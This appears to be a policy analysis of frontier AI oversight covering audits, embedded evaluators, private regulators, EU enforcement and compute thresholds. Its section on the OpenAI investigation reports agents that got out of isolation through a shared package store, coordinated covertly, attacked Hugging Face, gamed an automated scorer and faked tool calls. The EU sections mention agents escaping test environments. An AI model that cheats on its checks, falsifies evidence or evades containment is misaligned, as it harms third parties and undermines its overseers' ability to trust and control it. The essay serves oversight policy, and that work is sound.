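The word "audit" covers several activities that give the state different information. An audit of documents compares what a company did with what a law or its own policy required. It can give the regulator more of what the developer already knows. It adds little to the developer's own knowledge, although an auditor may notice something in the files that the company overlooked.

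Testing a model can reveal hazards its developer does not know about, as AISI's tests have done. But testers see the model under their own conditions, so they learn little about what happens in the developer's training runs and internal experiments.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, talk to its staff and see internal data. They can ask for more files when one puzzles them, and can watch how the company uses a model before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so neither a yearly audit of documents nor a test of a finished model would have caught the attack as it happened. An embedded evaluator might have, if they had been watching the right experiment.

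### Illinois requires audits, California regulates auditors

Illinois is the first state to make independent audits compulsory for frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, often called SB 315, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that the audits begin a year later. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an audit works like this:

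- Each year the developer picks and pays an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.
- The auditor sees all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may restrict copying and note-taking, and may insist that the auditor read everything on its premises.
- The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, assesses its internal controls, and lists its own staff's conflicts of interest.
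- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

The auditor checks compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. As in California, each developer writes its own framework, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company follows a weak one. The audit also does not have to include testing a model. The state may see less than the auditor, because the developer can redact trade secrets and security details even from the copy that officials request. However, the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some.

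Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but does not make them apply for state approval. It also requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Accountants have long had such standards, but hardly any exist for frontier model safety.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Neither requires any developer to have an audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), AB 1405 makes it unlawful from 2029 to audit compliance with the state's AI laws without registering. Registered auditors cannot review their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years.

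SB 813 adds a voluntary credential. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations" if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows these organizations to accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency can end a designation for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor security. It must also convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies, to identify standards. The groups' work might eventually give Illinois's auditors standards to follow.

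Nine days after signing the bill, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria by 1 May 2027, earlier than the law required. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stationing verifiers inside frontier developers. BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued that before the state builds such a system, policymakers should establish where independent verification is needed. It added that the credibility of verification depends on the quality of the organisations that perform it. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* is more cautious. It orders a study of whether to set up such a system and whether to license the organisations in it.

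### Voluntary promises

The federal government does not require independent audits. In *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules, Tam notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would do so, but none has become law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have, however, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. According to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities internally, use independent external audits, and have a board committee oversee both the internal and external reports.

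Reporting to a board committee can be useful, since directors can overrule a manager who wants to ignore a finding. But the committee is part of the company, so the Accord adds nothing to what the state knows unless someone passes the findings on. The signatories have since agreed to appoint an auditor by the end of December, but that commitment leaves largely open what the auditor will see.

Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September to host embedded evaluators. Because the pledges are voluntary, each company can decide whom to admit, what to show them and when they must leave. Outsiders will get some evidence of whether the pledges are working, because Illinois requires large developers releasing a new model to publish how far outside evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks.

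### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what embedded outsiders can learn. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, carried it out. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026, spent six days on its premises, and published their findings on 26 August. They took no payment.

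OpenAI gave the evaluators about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the unauthorised message board the agents had used to coordinate. The evaluators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and several times they got it. They could not question the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use that model either.

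| What they found | How they checked it | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. | They traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts, and concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant activity. | Agents also communicated in other places, and most transcripts lacked small parts. |
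| The agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible. | They read the agents' reasoning, mostly through AI tools that summarised it. | The tools may have made the agents' motives look better than they were. |
| About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked. | They searched the transcripts and found at least 96 cases, all small tests. | Subtler fakes would be harder to spot by design. |

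These findings include much more than an incident report under California's law would. Officials could have read that agents had broken into another company without finding out that the agents had recruited one another, or that some had learned to falsify the evidence.

But the outside investigators answered only seven agreed questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out the agents' use of message boards during training since May, the breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could therefore say what the agents had done, but not what a regulator would probably most want to know: how training had produced agents willing to do it, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

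OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement. To address this, the investigators stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important without the text noting it. The text marks one deletion, about how the main model was trained and used. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on LessWrong thought this arrangement far too restrictive, and wanted the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. The reader suggested that legislation might compel companies to accept such investigations after a serious enough incident.

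Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they could not rule them out. They say they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI.

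More money would solve part of this, since the credits for this one investigation would have used 4% of CAISI's annual budget. It would not remove the dependence on OpenAI's model, because using a competitor's model would mean sending that competitor OpenAI's unredacted transcripts. An auditor might avoid both problems by running a model with downloadable weights on the developer's premises, if that model were good enough.

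The length of the visit also affected what the investigators learned. The original plan gave them two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, and each time they learned enough to expand and revise the report significantly. They had six days in all, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would cover whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause.

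### Letting private bodies regulate

Auditors usually check a company against rules that somebody else has written. Some proposals would let private bodies write the rules as well. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, set out one version in Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*:

1. A law allows the government to authorise private bodies and oversee them. It can authorise as many as it likes.
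2. A developer may choose to join one. The body checks whether the developer meets a heightened standard of care, and certifies it if so.
3. In return, the developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.
4. The bodies compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance, with safeguards against a race to the bottom.

Ball prefers to regulate whole companies because a model can change almost weekly, so a certificate for any one version would go out of date. He also doubts that a central government regulator could adapt fast enough. Since only a few firms build frontier models, he thinks the state can oversee them without a huge increase in its capacity.

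Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a similar but compulsory scheme in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve them. Companies must buy regulation from one of these regulators, and can switch between them. The government monitors the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that falls short.

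Both schemes would give the state a short list of bodies to oversee in place of a large and changing technical subject. Both also need the state to tell a good private regulator from a bad one, which is hard when the outcome that matters is a rare disaster. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and another's have a 5% chance. After five years, there is about a 74% chance that neither group has caused one, in which case the regulators' records look the same. The government would have to judge them by their methods, which takes some of the expertise that the schemes were meant to let it do without.

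Ball's scheme also weakens a deterrent by protecting developers from lawsuits. Liability can deter a developer from choosing disturbances that the state cannot counter. The trade is worthwhile if the private body prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have, but nobody has evidence on that yet.

California considered a similar exchange and backed away from it. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the successive versions. Under a 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies for three years at a time, and courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if one of these bodies had certified its model. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it. Compared with the 2025 version,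 this gives developers less reason to buy an audit and injured people a better chance in court.

### What a yearly audit misses

A two-week audit at a random time of year has about a 4% chance of overlapping a three-day attack. An auditor can still investigate afterward from records, as Wijk and colleagues did. But if audits are annual, the next one would come an average of six months after an event at a random date, and the state would then get the report up to 30 days after the company did. An audit on that schedule can help correct a weak policy, but it comes much too late to stop an agent.

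The records also have to contain the right facts. Janssen gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a person could have stopped an agent in time. A log of what the agent did and when is not enough to determine this. It would also have to show who had the authority to intervene and how long they had. An auditor cannot add those facts months later, so auditors probably do the most good when they help decide what a company records.

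Even when controls work all year, an annual audit's findings depend on how the auditor checks them. In the Hugging Face case, agents in separate test environments found one another through a shared store of software packages. An auditor could have approved the isolation controls after only asking whether OpenAI had a policy of isolating its agents, but might have found the hole by trying to pass a message from one environment to another.

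Standing access would shorten the delay. The developer could give evaluators a permanent desk and a live feed of its monitoring data, and let them choose which experiments to examine. However, evaluators who work with the same engineers for a year may become reluctant to embarrass them. Regular rotation would help, but evaluators would then leave just as they learned how the company works. Embedded evaluators also need to be able to report to someone outside the company. Otherwise they improve its controls but leave the state as badly informed as before.

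### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Illinois forbids fees that depend on the findings, but auditors may still feel pressure to please a developer to get next year's contract. Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, so an auditor that loses one may lose a big part of its income. A developer can also shop around. Suppose nine out of ten competent auditors would report a certain practice as a material deviation. If the state assigned one of the ten at random, it would have a 90% chance of hearing about the practice, but it would have no chance if the developer could identify the tenth auditor beforehand and hire it.

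Some evidence from outside AI suggests that auditors' dependence on the firms they audit is a serious problem, and that better design can reduce it. Plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central pool, and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. With the new arrangement they reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

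The result may apply only partly to AI audits. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Planted flaws could test a government agency's detectors, and they would also give a regulator a more repeatable way to measure its auditors' performance.

A levy on large developers would be the frontier AI equivalent of the central pool. California could assign auditors from its register. Developers would object that an assigned auditor might be a poor match for their systems or also work for a competitor. Both objections have some merit, so the state could let each developer reject one or two auditors.

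### The same few experts

Illinois wants auditors that have employed experts in frontier model safety. Many of those experts learned the subject at a frontier developer, and California's 12-month rule will keep some of them away from the company they know best. Auditors will also recruit from the same small pool as AISI, CAISI and the AI Office. A state that creates a market for auditors might lose its own specialists to it.

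The private firms do have some advantages. They are free of the pay and nationality rules that hamper the AI Office, and developers' fees cover their costs. A specialist who audits four companies in a year may also notice a problem at one that he first saw at another, whereas each company's staff see only that company.

Auditors add more when they miss different flaws from the developer. If a developer's safety team and an auditor each overlook one flaw in ten, together they overlook one in a hundred when their mistakes are independent. If the auditor learned its methods at the developer and runs the same tests, they could still overlook one in ten. A regulator that designates auditors should therefore choose some with unusual methods, even if they look less polished.

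### Making auditors answerable

An auditor that could lose money over a careless report would investigate more carefully. Legislators could let people injured by a model sue the auditor as well as the developer, but no audit firm could pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people. Sensible firms facing that risk would refuse the work or fill their reports with reservations.

Losing the right to practise is probably a better threat, since it is proportionate to what the firm has to lose. Under AB 1405, California can remove an auditor from its register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Illinois will require audits a year before California's registration duty begins, but it has no register of its own. It could create the same threat with little effort by accepting only auditors on California's list.

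## Enforcement powers and supervisory discretion

An auditor can report a fault, but the developer has to correct it only if someone with authority insists. Better testers, reports and auditors therefore do little to help a regulator that has too few ways to respond, like the inspectorate that could only warn a firm or close it.

### Between a letter and a ban

Suppose an agency can respond to a flaw in a model only by sending a letter or banning the model. The table shows the public's loss, on an invented scale, under each response to four kinds of flaw. It also includes a response the agency does not yet have, an order to fix the flaw. The letter changes nothing, the ban deprives the public of the model's benefits, and the fix causes some delay and does not fully cure a severe flaw. Bold type marks the best response in each row.

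| Flaw | Letter | Ordered fix | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | **0** | 3 | 10 |
| Minor | **2** | 3 | 10 |
| Serious | 6 | **3** | 10 |
| Severe | 20 | 15 | **10** |

When the agency can only send a letter or impose a ban, it does best to ban in severe cases and send a letter in the rest. If the four flaws are equally common, the average loss is 4.5. A new test that separates minor flaws from serious ones would not reduce this loss, because the agency would send a letter for both.

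Once the agency can order a fix, the average loss falls to 3.75 and the test becomes worth having. Without the test, the agency would order a fix for minor and serious flaws alike, and the average loss would be 4. Adding the fix order as a third response also raises the agency's variety from 1 bit to 1.6 bits.

Intermediate responses also make threats more believable. When an agency can only send a letter or impose a ban, a developer whose system has a serious flaw can expect a letter, because a ban would harm the public more than the flaw does. The developer can no longer count on that once the agency can also order a fix.

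### The Commission's steps

The table lists the European Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models. It quotes the Commission's pages *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, which reproduce the AI Act as amended in July 2026.

| Step | What the Commission may do, and when | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Ask for the documents a developer must keep, or "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" | Requests from August, and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
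| Its own evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient", or to investigate systemic risks | None announced |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Tell a developer to meet the Act's general duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" | None announced |
| Market restriction (Article 93) | "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" | None announced |
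| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

The request and the evaluation are detectors, and the other steps are effectors. Article 93 also lets the Commission accept a developer's promise to reduce a systemic risk and make the promise binding. If restriction, withdrawal and recall are counted separately, the Commission has seven kinds of effector, or 2.8 bits of variety, not counting the different sizes of fine it can choose.

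WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the maximum fine is the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. According to Mondaq, the Commission can also fine a company that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted 13 days before the European Commission's enforcement powers began, lets officials evaluating a model demand access to its weights, to the computers that host it, and to anything the company's own employees can use. Officials can also make the company switch off logs that would record the tests, which should make it harder for the company to prepare for the next ones.

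The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. If it always did, its response would depend more on how long a case had lasted than on how dangerous the model was. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health.

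Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation, but it can restrict a model without one if that is "necessary and appropriate". The small size of the unit that evaluates models therefore limits how often the Commission can use the milder step.

### The first requests

Before August 2026, the Commission's access depended on each developer's goodwill. In May, *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reported that OpenAI had offered access to a model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not covered access.

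Accounts differ on when the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers and was therefore well placed to know, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent them. Mondaq gives 29 August, probably because of a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend before 1 September. The Commission therefore first used its powers after 22 days, not 27.

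The Commission sent the safety questions to some of the most advanced developers. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the questions covered cybersecurity, the physical protection of buildings and equipment, and measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what developers had done about outside evaluators' recommendations. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

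In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical dialogue with developers as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

### Questions about the escaped agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their agents' attacks in July before telling the public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relies on a Euronews report, says the Commission found these voluntary accounts insufficient.

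According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents on Friday 6 November. That was 109 days after OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Commission may have sent earlier questions, since Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of both companies on 14 October.

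The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and whether any had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

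KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates the companies' replies to 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

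After four months, the Commission has not publicly gone beyond asking questions. This is not necessarily a failure, since the answers could justify a stronger step. But the response is slow compared with an attack that took three days, and it can at most make another attack less likely.

### Whether the Act covers an escape

The Commission may also have less power over these incidents than its list of powers suggests. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this puts the summer's attacks outside the law. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules, which do not apply during testing, begin to apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market.

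On that reading, officials could act after an agent escaped, but could not check beforehand whether the developer could contain it. They would be error-controlled, in Ashby's sense, for accidents that happen before a release. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek points out that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks from development. If the courts accept that argument, the Commission could question a developer's precautions before anything goes wrong. If they reject both arguments, it could do little beyond dialogue in such cases.

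### Wills's case for supervision

Officials who work through written requests mostly learn only what they think to ask about. Each request under Article 91 has to specify the information required, and officials cannot specify an incident they do not know about.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills argues for closer contact between regulators and developers, modelled on bank supervision. Bank supervisors have access to non-public information and discretion over how to act on it. They read internal documents, interview employees at all levels, sit in on meetings and look at new products before they go on sale. They can then offer informal guidance, require changes, delay a launch or escalate further.

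Discretion lets supervisors fit their demands to each firm. They might press one developer to monitor its agents better and another to protect its weights, whereas a single rule would impose the same requirements on both. Wills also expects companies to be more forthcoming if that earns them lighter treatment. Developers could not opt out, because only companies that submitted to supervision would be legally allowed to carry out certain activities, such as training very large models.

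The AI Office's dialogues already resemble supervision, but they depend more on the developer's cooperation. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interviewing engineers or attending meetings. According to Mondaq, the Commission can conduct interviews and inspect premises when it supervises certain AI systems built on these models. Extending those powers to the models themselves would therefore not be a large step.

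Wills does not recommend supervision for every industry. His paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow it only under three conditions:

- No other approach to regulation can achieve the objective.
- The objective matters enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion.
- Supervision could actually achieve the objective.

Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three. The claim that nothing else would work is hard to establish. California's reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and a yearly audit would probably have missed it while it was happening. But nobody has yet tried heavy liability or randomly assigned auditors on frontier developers, so it is still only a prediction that these alternatives would fail.

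Whether the objective outweighs the risks depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Wills concedes that many of the most serious AI risks are "currently speculative". He sees this as a reason for supervision, because it lets officials watch for danger without imposing rigid rules. Someone who expects the danger never to appear would see supervision only as a burden.

The feasibility condition seems the most doubtful at present. A supervisor who cannot follow the engineers' discussion gains little from attending it, and bank supervision did not prevent the 2008 crisis.

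### Capture and arbitrary treatment

Wills lists capture, in which officials become too deferential to the firms they oversee, among the drawbacks of supervision. He thinks the risk is especially high where those firms pay much more than the government does. He also accepts that discretion can produce arbitrary or biased decisions, which is in tension with the rule of law.

Both faults weaken the link between what a firm did and what happens to it. The information that a response R carries about a disturbance D is

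I(D;R) = H(R) − H(R|D)

where H(R|D) is again the uncertainty about the response once the disturbance is known. Take four equally common flaws and four responses, one suited to each. A careful official matches them perfectly and achieves 2 bits. A fully captured official sends a letter every time, which gives 0 − 0 = 0 bits. One who picks at random gives 2 − 2 = 0 bits. The captured official's record looks calm and the arbitrary official's looks busy, but neither contains any information about the flaws.

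A reviewer could therefore look for capture by comparing the official's responses to each firm with that firm's flaws. A file full of letters is not proof of capture by itself, because the firm may have had only trivial flaws. The reviewer needs to learn about the flaws from someone other than the official, such as a separate team that re-examines a few closed cases.

The EU's safeguards do more to protect firms from harsh enforcement than to protect the public from lenient enforcement. Before being fined, a developer sees the Commission's preliminary findings, has at least 21 days to answer them, and can get access to the file. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office, and the Commission must hear them before closing a case that began with their complaint. People whom a dangerous model might injure have no comparable role in those proceedings.

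Rotating officials between firms would help prevent capture, but it would lose knowledge, just as rotating embedded evaluators would. Requiring written reasons for every departure from earlier practice would make arbitrary treatment easier to spot. Neither measure is expensive, and both would still let officials treat different cases differently.

Varying demands may also leave companies unsure how to comply. Publishing decisions, with trade secrets removed, would reduce this uncertainty over time.

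### The experts that supervision needs

Supervision is more demanding for officials than rule enforcement, because they have to decide what to look for as well as whether a company has complied. Wills argues that governments can offer talented people public service and real decision-making power. That may attract some specialists, but the AI Office has struggled with salaries and recruitment even though its staff write and enforce the world's most far-reaching AI rules.

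A small staff can still supervise a few firms. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Tech Policy Press that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement, and that they should concentrate on the developers of the most capable models. If all 35 did only that, five developers would get seven people each. That looks workable for supervision but thin given that the same officials also have to pursue more than 30 companies about their training data.

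Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The implementing regulation requires it to consider any contracts the experts have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. These experts help more with a single evaluation than with day-to-day supervision, and the Commission draws them from the same small pool as everyone else.

Supervisors also collect secrets, which makes them a target for hackers, as Wills acknowledges. The risk grows with their level of access, so inspecting a model's weights on the company's premises is less risky than taking a copy back to Brussels.

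### Powers that officials hesitate to use

Governments may also pressure a regulator. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in 2026, under a different law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could provoke a similar reaction, since both are American.

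There is no direct evidence that this pressure has slowed the Commission's work on AI. Virkkunen says that a request for information is always the first action, so the past four months may reflect normal procedure. The Google fine also shows that the Commission was willing to act despite American criticism of its digital rules. But the Financial Times, as Uuk summarises it, reports that Brussels hopes Trump's losses in the November midterm elections will make a global agreement on AI easier. If US elections also affected when the Commission used its powers, its responses would depend partly on something unrelated to the danger of any model, and H(R|D) in the formula above would rise.

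Campaigners want the Commission to act before such hesitation becomes a habit. Researchers and civil-society groups wrote in July that the credibility of the regime "depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances", and Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The open letter that asked the EU to verify developers' claims also called for "the full escalation ladder", in Uuk's summary. They are right about deterrence, because a developer that expects no penalty will not change its behaviour to avoid one. But a penalty that the courts later annulled would weaken deterrence, and the dispute over testing makes annulment a real possibility.

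Regulators would find less conspicuous responses easier to use under pressure. A foreign government has little to denounce in a binding commitment that the developer itself offered. This is another advantage of having options between a letter and a ban, provided that officials do not accept weak commitments just to avoid a quarrel.

### A rule is a response chosen in advance

A fixed rule assigns a response to each category of event before the event happens. It can use no more responses than it has categories, and its drafters have to guess which cases belong together. Discretion lets a supervisor choose the response after seeing the case, so the response can depend on details that no legislator foresaw.

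Suppose a rule for the table of flaws bans severe cases and prescribes letters for everything else, using a sign of severity that anyone can read. Its average loss is 4.5, compared with 3.75 for an official with discretion and perfect judgment. A less reliable official might sometimes mistake a severe flaw for a serious one and order a fix when only a ban will do. He would have to make that mistake in 60% of severe cases before his average loss was as high as the rule's.

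If the severe flaw can cause a disaster, so that the loss from an inadequate fix is 100 instead of 15, discretion beats the rule only when the official misjudges fewer than one severe case in 30. Discretion is therefore most valuable where errors are tolerable and cases differ. A fixed rule is better for a catastrophic hazard that has a clear sign. Many of the worst hazards from AI may not have one, which is the best argument for having skilled officials examine them.

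Rules are also faster, because somebody has already made the decision. A rule requiring developers to stop any test in which an agent reaches the open internet could take effect within minutes, whereas a supervisor would first have to hear what had happened. But a company can study a rule and stay just inside it, which is harder to do with an official who can change what they ask.

The EU AI Act sets many of the developers' duties but leaves the Commission free to decide what to do about a breach, because Articles 91, 92 and 93 all provide that it "may" act. Legislators could replace that word with "shall" for a few events, for instance by requiring an evaluation whenever a developer reports that an agent has left its test environment. Officials would then be unable to ignore such a case out of sympathy for the company or fear of a foreign government. Each compulsory evaluation would take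 staff away from other work, so the list of such events would have to be short.

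## Compute thresholds: deciding which developers to watch

The EU's AI Office has a few dozen enforcement staff, who cannot supervise every developer closely. The EU and several American states decide which developers to watch mainly by using a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

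### Estimating training compute

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, again and again as it processes data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations this takes. A single Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, would need about a thousand years at full speed to perform 10²⁵ of them, so developers run thousands of chips for months. Multiplying four numbers gives an estimate:

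training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre that Heim also worked on, give typical values. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they usually achieve 20% to 60% of their peak, and a large run lasts two to four months. Assuming 40% and 70 days, or about 6 million seconds:

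16,384 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6.05 million ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A second method estimates training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data, not from the chips used. Processing one token of training data takes about six operations for each active parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. For Llama's 405 billion parameters, this method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed version gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

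The close match is partly due to the choice of 40% and 70 days. At 20% and 60 days the first method gives 1.7 × 10²⁵, and at 60% and 120 days it gives 1.0 × 10²⁶. An outsider who knew only the number and type of chips could therefore tell that the model had passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but not whether it had reached the American threshold of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two when developers disclose the other details.

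Lawmakers had good reasons to choose this measure. Developers have to plan their use of chips, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts. Erben and colleagues think developers can be fairly certain that a model will cross a threshold one to three weeks before the main training begins. An agency notified at that point has months to prepare its tests, whereas a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would require testing a finished model. Large runs are also expensive, so a threshold spares universities and small firms.

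Finally, training compute roughly tracks capability. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute tended to make fewer errors in predicting text. But compute predicts a model's average performance over many tasks much better than its performance on any one of them. This seriously limits the usefulness of compute to an agency concerned mostly with a few tasks, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

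### The thresholds in each law

| Law | Threshold | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | 10²³ FLOP | The model counts as general-purpose if it can also generate language, or images or video from text |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and so poses systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The company is a frontier developer, and a large one if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
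| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations, with a revenue test | Much the same as in California |
| President Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ operations | The company had to report to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in 2025 |

The EU has two main compute thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines use the lower one to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The higher one, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the Act itself. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, a model that passes it "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

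A developer can contest the presumption but bears the burden of proof. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities. If the developer loses, the model counts as posing systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions.

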